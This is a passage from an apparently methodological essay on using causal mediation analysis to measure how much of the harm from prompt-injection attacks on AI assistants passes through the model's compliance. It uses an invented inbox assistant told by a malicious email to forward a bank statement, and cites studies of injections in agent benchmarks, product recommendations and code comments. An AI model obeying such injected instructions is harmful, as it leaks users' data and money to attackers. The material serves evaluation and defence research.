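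| Reference interaction | $I \times k_0$ | The assistant would have omitted the real email anyway, but this matters only because of the false date |
| Mediated interaction | $I \times (k_1 - k_0)$ | The assistant omits the real email because of the instruction, and this matters only because of the false date |
| Pure indirect effect | $(p_{01} - p_{00}) \times (k_1 - k_0)$ | The assistant omits the real email because of the instruction, and this would have been enough without the false date |

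The natural direct effect is the sum of the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction, and the natural indirect effect is the sum of the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect. For Pearl's training programme, these four parts are 20, 12, 10.5 and 3.5 points, in that order, so the natural direct effect is 32 points and the natural indirect effect is 14.

The mediated interaction needs both paths, so one could reasonably count it on either side. Moving it to the direct side is the same as reversing the order of subtraction. Instead of adding the instruction first and letting compliance respond afterwards, one changes compliance first, with no instruction present, and then adds the instruction. This uses a different hybrid, Y(0, M(1)):

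$$\text{TE} = \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(1))] - E[Y(0,M(1))]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0,M(1))] - E[Y(0,M(0))]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Pearl calls the indirect part of this version the "natural indirect effect", so published figures under that name are not always comparable. For the training programme it is 3.5 points instead of 14. Pearl attributes 14 points of the improvement to the programme's ability to stimulate homework, but extra homework without the rest of the programme would explain only 3.5. For the aspirin patient, the drug's whole effect is either indirect or direct, depending on the order chosen.

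For the inbox assistant, k₀ is zero, so there is no reference interaction, and CDE(0) is 3 points. The other 22 points are a mixture of mediated interaction and pure indirect effect that depends on p₀₁, the harm rate if the assistant attempted the transfer with no malicious email in the inbox.

| Harm rate of an attempt without the email (p₀₁) | Indirect and direct, instruction added first | Indirect and direct, compliance changed first |
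|---|---|---|
| 57% | 22 and 3 | 22 and 3 |
| 32% | 22 and 3 | 12 and 13 |
| 2% | 22 and 3 | 0 and 25 |

At 57% there is no interaction, and both orders give the same result. At 2% an attempt is harmless unless the email is also present. This could happen if the user has to approve every transfer and does so only because the email contains a convincing pretext. In that case, compliance is necessary for 22 points of harm but could not produce any of them alone.

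Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding the treatment first when the question is whether an effect passes through the mediator, and changing the mediator first when the question is whether there is also a direct effect. Someone who only wants to describe the effect should report both. In the inbox example, adding the instruction first is also more practical. No unattacked run includes an attempt, so p₀₁ does not appear in the data, and to measure it an experimenter would have to make the assistant attempt the transfer unprompted. The figure of 22 can be calculated without p₀₁, but it doesn't show how much the harm depends on other things in the email.

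### A share of the effect is not a share of blame

*Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* defines the usual "percentage mediated" as the sum of the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction, divided by the total effect. For the inbox assistant this is 22/25, or 88%. This is a share of the total effect, so it doesn't imply that the model bears 88% of the blame and something else bears the other 12%.

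But by the same reasoning, the attacker would account for 100%, because none of the 25 points would occur without the malicious email. If a filter on outgoing messages could have stopped every transfer, its absence might account for another 88%. These shares add up to far more than 100% because removing any one of several causes would have prevented the same losses.

The percentage attributed to compliance also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Steen and Vansteelandt show that on a ratio scale, the direct and indirect effects multiply instead of adding. The attack multiplies the inbox assistant's harm rate by 13.5, from 2% to 27%. The direct path multiplies it by 2.5, and compliance multiplies it by a further 5.4. Measured in logarithms, compliance accounts for about 65% of the effect, compared with 88% on the additive scale, although the harm rates are the same.

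The percentage mediated can also be below 0 or above 100. Suppose the malicious email makes the assistant more careful when it resists, so that only 1% of those runs end in harm. The total effect is then 22.6 points, the direct effect is −1 point, and the indirect effect is 23.6 points, or 104% of the total.

A split by path can still matter to a judgment of blame if some rule makes one path wrongful. Pearl quotes a 1996 US court ruling that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. This question concerns a direct effect, but the law makes the direct path wrongful. For the inbox assistant, a rule might judge a developer strictly for leaks in refusals, which careful design could have avoided, and more leniently for compliance with an attack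 that nobody had seen before. Under such a rule, the 3 points could count more heavily against the developer than the 22.

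## Can compliance count as a mediator if it is part of the output?

An analyst can tell whether a model complied only by looking at its output, T, which includes everything the model writes and every tool call it makes. Compliance is therefore a function of the output, M = g(T). Making a model comply requires choosing which complying output it produces, just as making an essay longer requires choosing which words to add.

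That choice matters because some complying outputs are more competent than others. In the invented inbox example, the assistant complied in 40 of 100 attacked runs, and 24 of those 40 ended in harm. Suppose it sent the right statement to the right address in those 24 runs and mistyped the address in the other 16. If the assistant complied in every run, the harm rate would be 100% with only correct statements and addresses, 0% with only mistyped addresses, and 60% with the current mix of the two.

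Setting M to 0 is ambiguous too, because an assistant that doesn't comply may ignore the email or may refuse in a way that leaks the account number. The 5% harm rate in attacked runs without compliance reflects this assistant's mixture of the two. If the assistant always ignored the email when it didn't comply, that rate might be 2%, the same as with a neutral email. The indirect effect would then be 25 points instead of 22, and the direct effect would be zero.

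An analyst could avoid the ambiguity by making the whole output the mediator. But if the user never sees the malicious email herself, the email can harm her only through what the assistant does. For any given output t, Y(1, t) then equals Y(0, t), so

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(1,T(0))] - E[Y(0,T(0))] = 0$$

and the indirect effect equals the total effect. This would be true of any model and any instruction, so it tells us nothing about compliance. The successful theft and the leaking refusal both count as indirect effects.

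```
              +---> M  (compliance) --------+
              |                             v
X ----> T ----+                             Y
              |                             ^
              +---> U  (rest of output) ----+
```

In this picture, the "direct" effect of the instruction runs through U, the other features of the output. Social scientists who study conversations have a similar problem. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical study that randomly assigns people to a polite or a rude chatbot to test whether incivility changes their attitudes to democracy. A therapist assigned to the rude chatbot soon calms the exchange, while an internet troll insults the chatbot and makes the exchange worse. Random assignment reveals the effect of the chatbot's prompt but not the effect of incivility itself, because the amount of incivility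 depends partly on the participant. Similarly, randomising a malicious instruction reveals the effect of the instruction but not the effect of compliance itself.

Researchers have several ways around this problem, but each of them changes the question.

### Blocking the tool call

When an agent uses a tool, the model writes the call, and then software outside the model executes it. If M means that the model proposes the call, compliance comes before the harm, and a gate between the model and the tool can stop the call.

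*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) uses a definition of this kind on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. An agent complies if, after reading the injection, it issues a tool call that would change something and that contains one of the attacker's identifiers, such as an account number or email address. AgentDojo's check counts only attacks that fully achieve their goal. Where both measures apply, every attack that passed AgentDojo's check also counted as compliance. The compliance measure also includes attacks that succeeded only in part, as when an agent sent money to the attacker but got the subject line wrong.

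To force the model to propose a call, an experimenter would still have to choose an address and an attachment, but blocking a call avoids that choice because the call fails whatever it contains. The experimenter can therefore measure the harm rate when the malicious email is present and the gate blocks every call that follows its instructions. Subtracting this rate from the ordinary harm rate under attack gives the harm that the gate prevents.

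However, an assistant that tries and is blocked by a gate may behave differently from one that never tries. It may look for another route, or quote the account number when telling the user that it could not forward the March statement. Its behaviour may also depend on the gate's error message. So the experiment shows how much harm a gate prevents, but not how much would remain if the model learned to ignore the email.

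A gate may also prevent harm that does not come from the instruction's effect on compliance. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) gives a counterexample that fits the attack on the deadline email. Suppose the assistant leaves this email out of a share p of its summaries, with or without an instruction to do so. The user misses the deadline only if the email is missing and she believes the attacker's false date. The attack then raises the rate of missed deadlines from 0 to p. A gate that forced the assistant to include the email would prevent every missed deadline, although the instruction never changed what the assistant did. This problem does not arise for the bank statement, because the assistant never tries to forward it without an instruction.

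Some attacks involve no separate act of compliance to block. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* excludes 19 travel cases from its measure of compliance because either the attacker's goal needed no harmful call or the user's own request contained the attacker's identifiers. After a jailbreak, the same text shows that the model complied and contains whatever a person might misuse, so a filter that blocks that text blocks the whole output.

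### Drawing compliance at random

Interventional effects replace each run's own value of compliance with a random draw. Let G(x) be a draw from the values of compliance that occur under instruction x among similar inboxes. The interventional indirect effect is

$$E[Y(1,G(1))] - E[Y(1,G(0))]$$

A natural effect uses the compliance value that the same run would have had under the other condition, whereas an interventional effect uses only the compliance rates. For the inbox assistant, the interventional effect compares the harm in two cases, one where the assistant complies in a random 40% of attacked runs and one where it complies in none. An analyst could also draw whole outputs at random from those in which the assistant complied. This would settle the question of competence because the draws would keep the assistant's actual mix of good and bad attempts.

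Miles objects that an interventional indirect effect can be large even when no single run has an indirect effect. Suppose the malicious email confuses the assistant in half of the runs. The confused assistant tries to forward the statement but always mistypes the address, so nothing leaks. In the other half, the assistant isn't confused and ignores the email, although it would have typed the address correctly if it had tried to forward the statement.

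| Share of runs | Complies with the email? | Would compliance cause harm? | Harm that occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, confused | yes | no | none |
| 50%, clear-headed | no | yes | none |

The interventional indirect effect is 25 points, even though the total effect is zero and compliance harms nobody. The overall compliance rate is 50%, so a random draw makes the assistant comply in half of the clear-headed runs, or a quarter of all runs, and all of these end in harm. In Miles's counterexample, which has the same structure, the interventional indirect effect can come arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction.

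The statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had argued that this could happen only in extremely unusual settings. The treatment would have to change the mediator in one set of individuals, and the mediator would have to change the outcome in a completely different set. Miles replies that relying on this argument means assuming that the two sets overlap. Miles also proves that the interventional effect can have the wrong sign even under an assumption of this kind.

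Complete separation is probably rare in AI models too, but partial separation may be common, since whatever makes a model easy to fool could also make it less competent. The small Llama model without refusals that Kothamasu and colleagues tested attempted every crime but completed none. If a model tends to comply when it is least competent, random draws will overstate the harm from its compliance.

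Lai, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, attribute a closely related problem with natural effects to omitted mediators. In the example, the omitted mediator is the assistant's confusion, which the email causes and which affects both compliance and competence. They recommend adding such variables to the model as mediators. An analyst who recorded the confusion would at least notice that the assistant complies only when it is bound to fail.

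Interventional effects are still useful for comparing policies. They measure what would happen if something changed how often the assistant complies, regardless of which runs it complies in. But they don't explain how the harm in the actual runs arose, and the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the ordinary total effect. In the example they add up to 25 points, even though the attack did no harm.

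### Splitting the instruction in two

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, intervene on parts of the treatment instead of the mediator. Their main example is smoking. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then measure the effect of smoking that does not go through blood pressure, without anyone having to set a smoker's blood pressure. They note that Pearl justified natural direct effects with similar stories, in which someone removes a component of the treatment without intervening on the mediator.

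The results are called separable effects, and they suit malicious emails well because the experimenter writes the treatment. In the inbox example, one component is the command to forward the bank statement to an outside address. The other is the information around it, such as a false claim that the bank has detected fraud on the account. The experimenter sends emails with both components, either one, or neither, and fills any gap with neutral text of the same length. In the rows below, the rates for the neutral email and the full attack come from the earlier example, and all the numbers are invented.

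| Email | Command | False claim | Runs with compliance | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | no | no | 0% | 2% |
| Claim only | no | yes | 0% | 3% |
| Command only | yes | no | 20% | 16% |
| Full attack | yes | yes | 40% | 27% |

Adding the false claim to the neutral email raises harm by 1 point, and then adding the command raises it by another 24, for a total effect of 25 points. If we add the command first, it accounts for 14 points and the claim for 11. The split depends on the order because 10 points of harm occur only when both components are present, as one would expect if the claim makes the command more convincing.

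An experimenter can measure all of these effects without deciding what counts as compliance. But we can treat the command's effect as the part that passes through compliance only if two further conditions hold. First, without the command, the claim must not change how often the assistant complies. Second, when the claim is present, the command must not change the harm rate among runs with the same compliance status.

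If both conditions hold, the mediation formula predicts the harm rate for the claim-only email from the results of the neutral email and the full attack. It predicts 5%, the harm rate among attacked runs in which the assistant did not comply. The actual rate in the table is 3%, so at least one condition must be false. The assistant never complies without a command, so the claim meets its condition. The command does not meet its own, perhaps because it provokes refusals that quote the account number. The command therefore raises the harm rate by 24 points, although the mediation formula attributes only 22 points to compliance.

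Robins and colleagues consider it an advantage that a future trial can refute the analysis in this way. They also prove that two arms cannot replace four if both components directly affect the same variable. An assistant's suspicion might be such a variable, since a strange command and an implausible claim could each raise it. This limit matters less for AI models than for smokers, because the experimenter can send all four emails, much as Nawal and colleagues used every combination of topic, operation and detail in their requests.

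Deciding where to divide the text into command and information is harder. A false claim that the bank needs the March statement by noon has no imperative verb, but an assistant might still treat it as a request. The outside address could belong with either the command or the information. Each division gives a valid answer about the texts the experimenter used, but the answer may change with the division.

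### Comparing runs by how they would respond

Principal stratification sorts runs into groups, called principal strata, by what the assistant would do both with and without the instruction. The assistant might take the requested action only when instructed, never, in both cases, or only when not instructed. An experimenter can create both conditions, so defining the groups doesn't require setting compliance or choosing a complying output.

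The groups are necessary because runs that show compliance under attack may differ from runs that show the same behaviour without it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) reports results that illustrate the problem. It tests injections against assistants that make suggestions unprompted, and measures how often the assistant recommends the attacker's target and how often a simulated user authorises it. In one environment, where GPT-5 played both the assistant and the user, the results were as follows:

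| | Neutral text | Full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends the target | 43.1% | 100.0% |
| User authorises it, of all cases | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| User authorises it, of cases with a recommendation | 27.4% | 88.2% |

According to the paper, the rates in the last row come from different subsets of cases, so the 61-point difference between them doesn't show how much more effective the attack made recommendations. With neutral text, the assistant recommended the target in fewer than half of the cases, and those may have been the ones where the target suited the user best.

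For runs in which the assistant complies only if instructed, there is a simple formula for the average effect of the instruction, the complier average effect:

$$\frac{E[Y \mid X=1] - E[Y \mid X=0]}{E[M \mid X=1] - E[M \mid X=0]}$$

For the inbox assistant, this is 25/40, or 62.5 points. The formula requires that the instruction never stops the assistant from doing something it would otherwise have done. A clumsy injection could violate this requirement by alerting the assistant to an email it would otherwise have left out of the summary. The formula also requires the instruction to cause harm only through compliance.

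The inbox example does not meet this last condition, because the attack also adds 1.8 harmful runs among the 60 in which the assistant resists. The formula counts these as part of the effect in the 40 runs in which the assistant complies. If both groups would have had the same 2% harm rate without the attack, the true effect in those 40 runs is 58 points, rather than the 62.5 the formula gives.

The error is much larger in the GPT-5 results. The attack raised authorisations by 76.4 points and recommendations by 56.9 points. If we treat the recommendation as compliance, dividing the first by the second gives a complier average effect of 134 points. No effect on a yes-or-no outcome can exceed 100 points, so the attack must have done more than produce additional recommendations.

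We can put a lower limit on the part of the attack's effect that doesn't depend on whether the assistant recommended the target. The assistant always recommended the target under attack, so in the 43.1% of cases where it did so under neutral text, it would have recommended the target either way. Under attack, the user declined in only 11.8% of all cases. Even if all of those were in this group, the user would have authorised the target in about 73% of the group, compared with 27.4% under neutral text. The attack therefore raised authorisations in this group by at least 45 percentage points, probably by changing what the assistant said in the target's favour.

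Jailbreaks can violate the condition in the opposite direction, because a prompt that makes a model comply may also make its answer worse. Researchers call this effect the jailbreak tax.

When its assumptions hold, the complier average effect measures how much harm follows, on average, in runs where the attack makes the assistant comply. It cannot divide harm between compliance and other paths, because it assumes there are no other paths. It also cannot identify which group a run belongs to, because each run shows what the assistant does under only one condition.

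### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Another approach accepts that compliance is a feature of the output and tries to estimate its effect on the people who receive that output. Imai and Nakamura (2026) developed such a method in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* and applied it to biographies of political candidates. Voters rate each biography from 0 to 100, and the aim is to learn how much a military background changes the rating. Biographies that mention military service also differ in length, education and family details, so simply comparing average ratings would mix in the effects of those differences.

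In their method, an open-weight language model writes the biographies or reproduces existing ones word for word. The researchers record the model's internal representation of each text, the numbers from which the model generates it. They turn off random sampling, so the representation fully determines the text and contains all its features, including those that influence voters.

But the representation also determines whether the candidate served in the military, so two biographies with the same representation cannot differ in military service, and comparing them cannot show its effect. Imai and Nakamura therefore train a neural network to compress the representation into a shorter summary, which they call a deconfounder. The network learns to predict ratings separately for biographies with and without military service, but uses the same summary for both. The summary should keep the other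 features that matter to voters and drop those that only reveal military service. Imai and Nakamura then estimate the effect of service by comparing biographies with and without it that have similar summaries.

*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026), a companion paper, tries the method on photographs of protests. People rate night-time photos as more violent, partly because those photos more often show fire, smoke and police. Darkness itself should have little effect, since the lighting of a scene can change while the violence stays the same. As expected, adjusting for the other features cut the estimated effect of night-time by more than half.

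The method assumes separability, which means that the feature of interest can change while the other features that affect the outcome stay the same. For example, we can remove the military service from a biography without changing its length. But we can't remove compliance and hold competence fixed, because the accuracy of the address and the choice of attachment exist only if the assistant attempts the transfer.

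Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, show that such estimates can be biased when the analyst's summary of the rest of the text is a poor approximation. In the inbox example, leaving competence out of the summary would cause this bias, but including it would reveal whether the assistant complied, so no output without compliance would be comparable to one with it. Imai and Nakamura recommend checking for this lack of comparable texts by using the summary to estimate the probability that each text has the feature. If many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the texts with and without the feature have too little in common.

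The method is better suited to comparing outputs that all comply. These vary in accuracy, detail and clarity, and an analyst could estimate how much each feature adds to the harm. That would explain why some compliant outputs are more harmful than others, but not how much of the harm the model would have avoided by refusing.

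## Which assumptions are needed to compute the split?

The mediation formula returns a number whether or not its assumptions hold. For the inbox assistant, it attributes 22 of the 25 points of harm to compliance, but this is valid only if nothing influences both compliance and harm, as the example assumes. In a real evaluation, the experimenter has to justify that assumption and several others, and can guarantee only some of them by design.

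### The conditions

Let C stand for everything the experimenter records about a run before it starts, such as the kind of inbox. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among runs with the same". Four things must be absent:

| What must be absent | In symbols | Does randomising the instruction guarantee this? |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding between instruction and harm | $Y(x,m) \perp X \mid C$ | yes |
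| Confounding between instruction and compliance | $M(x) \perp X \mid C$ | yes |
| Confounding between compliance and harm | $Y(x,m) \perp M \mid X, C$ | no |
| A confounder of compliance and harm that the instruction itself affects | $Y(x,m) \perp M(x') \mid C$ | no |

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, replace this list with a two-part assumption called sequential ignorability. The instruction must be as good as random among similar runs. Then, among similar runs with the same instruction, compliance must be as good as random too:

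$$Y(x',m) \perp M(x) \mid X = x,\, C$$

This must hold even when x and x′ differ, so it covers the last two rows of the table. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012) note in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* that randomisation can enforce the part about the instruction, but no experiment can enforce the part about compliance. An experimenter could randomise whether the assistant complies, but would then no longer see whether it would have complied on its own.

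The formula also assumes consistency, meaning the harm in a run depends on the instruction and on compliance, but not on how the compliance came about. Imai and colleagues give the example of a violation in which the outcome differs depending on whether someone set the mediator or it arose naturally. An assistant that looks for another route when a gate blocks its message would violate consistency too. Consistency also fails if one run affects the next, for instance by deleting files from a shared mailbox, so testers should reset the environment before each run.

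The last assumption is positivity, which requires every combination of instruction and compliance status to have some chance of occurring in every kind of inbox. The inbox example violates this version because the assistant never attempts the transfer without the malicious email. But Nguyen (2022) points out in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* that different effects need different versions of positivity. The hybrid Y(1, M(0)) uses harm rates under attack only for behaviour that also occurs without an attack, so for the inbox assistant it is enough that every kind of inbox includes some attacked runs without compliance. A strong attack can violate even this weaker condition. If the assistant always complies with the attack when the inbox belongs to an accountant, we cannot learn from the data what would have happened if it had resisted.

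### Randomising the instruction does not randomise compliance

Imai and colleagues illustrate confounding between mediator and outcome with an experiment on 136 students. Each student watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other presented it as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the public order report made students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about order. They could randomise which report each student saw, but not the students' attitudes. Conservative students might care more about order, and some might also have more sympathy for the Klan, whichever report they saw.

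In tests of AI models, the difficulty of the task, the content of the malicious instruction and the skill of the model can all be confounders, like political ideology. For example, a model may be more likely to send an innocuous email than to hold someone's files to ransom, which does far more damage. Pooling the two attacks would then make compliance look less harmful than it is.

Accountants' inboxes show how large the error can be. Suppose that half the inboxes belong to accountants, and that the 100 attacked runs in the inbox example break down as follows:

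| Inbox | Runs with compliance | Harmful | Runs without compliance | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 30 | 21 | 20 | 3 |
| Others | 10 | 3 | 40 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 24 | 60 | 3 |

The bottom row is unchanged and gives a harm rate of 5% without compliance. But accountants' inboxes make up half of all runs and only a third of the runs without compliance. The mediation formula corrects for this by weighting each kind of inbox by its share of all runs. Without compliance, the harm rate is 15% for accountants' inboxes and 0% for others, so the weighted average is 7.5%. This raises the direct effect from 3 points to 5.5 and lowers the indirect effect from 22 points to 19.5.

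This correction is possible only if the experimenter has recorded the kind of inbox. Recording it is easier in a laboratory than in most social science, because the experimenter chose the inboxes. The experimenter can also run one model many times on exactly the same input. The task, the malicious instruction and the model's skill are then the same in every run. If the environment is also the same, compliance varies only because the model samples its words at random. Such repetition removes every confounder that exists before the run starts, but not those that arise during it.

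### When the instruction changes the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a malicious email can change that reasoning. It might make the assistant suspicious, for example. A suspicious assistant is less likely to forward the statement, but it may also be more likely to write a refusal that quotes the account number. The reasoning, R, then affects both compliance and harm, and the instruction affects R. Leaving out the other arrows, the diagram looks like this:

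```
X ----> R ----> M ----> Y
        |               ^
        |_______________|
```

Recording the reasoning, R, does not solve the problem, because in the hybrid Y(1, M(0)) R would need different values along two paths in the same run. Compliance has to follow from the reasoning the assistant would have produced with a neutral email, while any harm that bypasses compliance has to follow from its reasoning under attack. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a "recanting witness".

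They prove that even the results of every possible experiment could not determine the effect in this situation. The proof compares two causal models that give the same results in every experiment but different values for the effect. In the inbox example, suppose the assistant reasons carefully in two thirds of runs with a neutral email and in one third of runs with a malicious one. The malicious email might make every careful run careless and every careless run careful, or it might turn a third of all runs from careful to careless and leave the rest unchanged. An experiment in which each run happens under only one condition gives the same results in both cases, but the hybrid can differ.

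Their medical example shows when a variable like R matters. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Researchers cannot isolate AZT's effect on survival with antibiotics held at the level patients would take without AZT, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. They can isolate the effect with painkillers held at that level, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. Likewise, the assistant's reasoning would cause no problem if it affected only whether the assistant complied. It causes one when it also affects how competently the assistant complies or what it writes when it refuses.

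Avin and colleagues note that the effect can still be computed if all the relationships are linear. Imai and colleagues discuss an alternative that permits adjustment for variables like R but requires the email's own effect on harm to be the same whether or not the assistant complies. This requirement would rule out the case where the user approves a transfer only because the email contains a convincing pretext.

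An analyst who follows Lai and colleagues in adding the reasoning to the model as a mediator can estimate the effect that passes through the reasoning by any route, the effect that passes through compliance but not the reasoning, and the remainder. This still requires assumptions about independence across conditions. This split may also be the wrong one, because if the assistant nearly always reasons its way into complying, nearly all the harm from compliance would count as an effect of the reasoning.

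### The cross-world assumption

The condition $Y(x,m) \perp M(x')$ requires the harm that would occur under one instruction, with compliance fixed at $m$, to be independent of the compliance that would occur under the other instruction. Researchers usually treat this as equivalent to having no confounder that the instruction affects. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) shows that the condition can fail even when no such confounder exists.

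Their example concerns older people who may have knee replacement surgery. The surgery improves quality of life, partly by helping people walk faster, and the question is how much of the benefit comes from walking speed. Suppose some people carry a gene that damages the knee and slows their walking. Surgery removes this effect, because the gene cannot damage an artificial joint. But the gene also makes scars heal badly, which lowers quality of life after surgery.

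The gene worsens scars, and so lowers quality of life, only in people who have had surgery, and it affects walking speed only in people who have not. It therefore doesn't confound the relationship between walking speed and quality of life within either group. But the people who would walk slowly without surgery are the same people who would scar badly with it. The hybrid combines their walking speed without surgery and their scars with it, and the mediation formula doesn't account for the link between the two.

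Something similar could happen when an attacker tells the assistant to leave an email about a deadline out of its summary and also shows the user a false date. Suppose the email has a vague subject line. Without an attack, the vagueness makes the assistant more likely to overlook the email. Under attack, the malicious instruction identifies the email exactly, so the vagueness no longer affects whether the assistant omits it. But the vagueness does make the user more likely to believe the false date.

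To see how much this matters, Andrews and Didelez calculated the error for 327,680 versions of the knee example. With a yes-or-no outcome and plausible values, the formula was wrong by at most 4 percentage points, although the relative error was almost 70% in one case. More extreme values produced larger errors.

A direct test would need what Robins and Greenland called a "crossover trial without carryover effects". Researchers would observe a person under one condition, return everything to its original state, and observe the same person under the other condition. This is more feasible with a model than with a person.

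### When the model never complies unprompted

The cross-world problem disappears if the assistant never takes the action without the malicious instruction. Then M(0) = 0 in every run, so the hybrid Y(1, M(0)) is simply Y(1, 0), and

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(1,0)] - E[Y(0,0)] = \text{CDE}(0)$$

$$\text{NIE} = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(1,0)]$$

The cross-world assumption holds automatically, because M(0) is a constant and a constant is independent of everything. We also no longer need two values for the model's reasoning, because in Y(1, 0) it stays as it is under attack and only compliance changes.

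An experiment can measure the split by randomly assigning each run to one of three conditions: a neutral email, a malicious email, or a malicious email with compliance blocked. In the inbox example, the harm rates would be 2%, 27% and 5%. The direct effect is the third rate minus the first, or 3 points, and the indirect effect is the second minus the third, or 22 points. With 1,000 runs in each condition, the margin of error would be about 1.6 points for the direct effect and 3 points for the indirect effect. Confounding between compliance and harm does not matter because the experimenter decides when to block compliance, but the experiment does depend on the consistency assumption.

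If blocking would change the assistant's behaviour too much, the analyst can try to estimate E[Y(1, 0)] from ordinary attacked runs by adjusting for the recorded reasoning:

$$E[Y(1,0)] = \sum_r E[Y \mid X=1, R=r, M=0]\; P(R=r \mid X=1)$$

Suppose the inboxes are all alike, and the assistant notices the attack in 50 of the 100 runs. It complies in 10 of those and refuses in 40, and 3 of the refusals leak account details. In the other 50 runs, it complies in 30 and ignores the email in 20, with no harm. The harm rate without compliance is therefore 7.5% when the assistant notices the attack and 0% when it does not, which averages to 3.75%. The direct effect is then 1.75 points and the indirect effect is 23.25. The unadjusted 5% was too high because the assistant had noticed the attack in 40 of the 60 runs without compliance, but in only half of all runs. This method works only if the model's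 written reasoning captures everything that affects both compliance and harm, and it may leave out some of what drives the model's behaviour.

The special case fails when the user's own task calls for the same action. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send her statement to a mortgage broker, and an attacker who controls the broker's address asks for the same thing in an email. The assistant would send the statement with or without the malicious email. A gate would also stop those transfers, so it would overstate the indirect effect, as it would for the deadline email.

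The estimates change little if the assistant rarely acts unprompted. Y(1, M(0)) and Y(1, 0) can differ only in runs where it does, so if that happens in 1% of runs, treating the rate as zero changes the estimated direct and indirect effects by at most 1 percentage point each. Testers can check the rate by counting how often the assistant acts when given the neutral email.

### When the measure of compliance already contains the harm

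All of this assumes the analyst can tell whether the model complied. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on completing unfinished programs. When a comment in the program requested something insecure, 77.4% to 92.3% of completions, depending on the model, contained a security weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary coding tasks.

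They define compliance as a tendency to follow instructions in the context regardless of who put them there, and they infer it from the rate of vulnerable code. They acknowledge that this proxy can be wrong in both directions, because a model may follow the comment without producing a weakness that the detectors recognise, or ignore the comment and make an unrelated mistake. The attack rates also depend on which detectors are used. Without the one that matches known patterns, the rates fell to about 62% to 79% for eight models and 46% to 54% for the other two.

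As evidence that these models follow insecure comments, the results are strong. Munir and colleagues also reviewed the completions and confirmed that they carried out the requested tasks. But the same measure could not serve as both compliance and harm in a mediation analysis, which they do not attempt. If M and Y are both "the code is vulnerable", the harm rate is 100% with compliance and 0% without it, by definition. The hybrid is then

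$$1 \times P(Y=1 \mid X=0) + 0 \times P(Y=0 \mid X=0) = P(Y=1 \mid X=0)$$

and the direct effect is zero. For the model with the highest attack rate, all 87.9 points of the difference between 92.3% and 4.4% would count as indirect. The result would be the same for a model that ignored every comment and wrote insecure code for some other reason. Counting only severe weaknesses as harm would not remove the circularity, because every harmful output would still count as compliance.

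The comparison also mixes the effect of the comment with the effect of the task, as Munir and colleagues say. The attack tasks were all small web applications in which a user's input reaches a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a security mistake. A cleaner design would keep the program the same and change only the comment. Munir and colleagues had no matched versions of their programs, and they note that a detector might flag the surrounding code in both versions. They suggest testing for the particular weakness that each comment requests. A separate attempt to exploit the finished program could then measure harm.

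Even an independent measure of compliance can distort the split if it makes mistakes. Suppose a judge misses 4 of the inbox assistant's 40 attempts, and those 4 are as likely to be harmful as the rest. Then 64 runs appear to be without compliance, and on average 5.4 of them, or 8.4%, are harmful. The direct effect appears to be 6.4 points instead of 3, and the indirect effect 18.6 instead of 22. Direct effects tend to be small, so missing one attempt in ten more than doubles the estimate here.

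### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst who cannot defend an assumption can drop it and report every value that the data still allow. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) does this for a trial in which infants at high risk of peanut allergy either ate or avoided peanuts. Among 530 infants with no initial reaction to a skin test, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts developed the allergy, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. The paper examines how much of this protection did not come through a measured change in the infants' antibodies.

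With all the usual assumptions, the direct effect was 6.6 of the 11.8 points. Without the cross-world assumption, it could be from −1.5 to 25.6 points. Assuming only randomisation, the range is −32.2 to 41.3 points. Breum and colleagues recommend reporting the point estimate with both ranges. They also show that separable effects, which come from splitting the treatment into components, have the same bounds as natural effects when randomisation is the only assumption. Switching to separable effects therefore does not narrow the range unless someone runs the experiment with separate components.

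For the inbox assistant, dropping the cross-world assumption alone changes nothing, because M(0) is always 0. Dropping the assumption of no confounding between compliance and harm changes a great deal. The 60 runs without compliance include 3 harmful ones, but the data do not show how many of the other 40 would have ended in harm if the assistant had resisted. Let q be that share. Then

$$\text{NIE} = 0.27 - (0.03 + 0.40\,q) = 0.24 - 0.40\,q$$

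| Share of complying runs that would have been harmful anyway (q) | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 points | 1 point |
| 5% | 22 points | 3 points |
| 15% | 18 points | 7 points |
| 60% | 0 points | 25 points |
| 100% | −16 points | 41 points |

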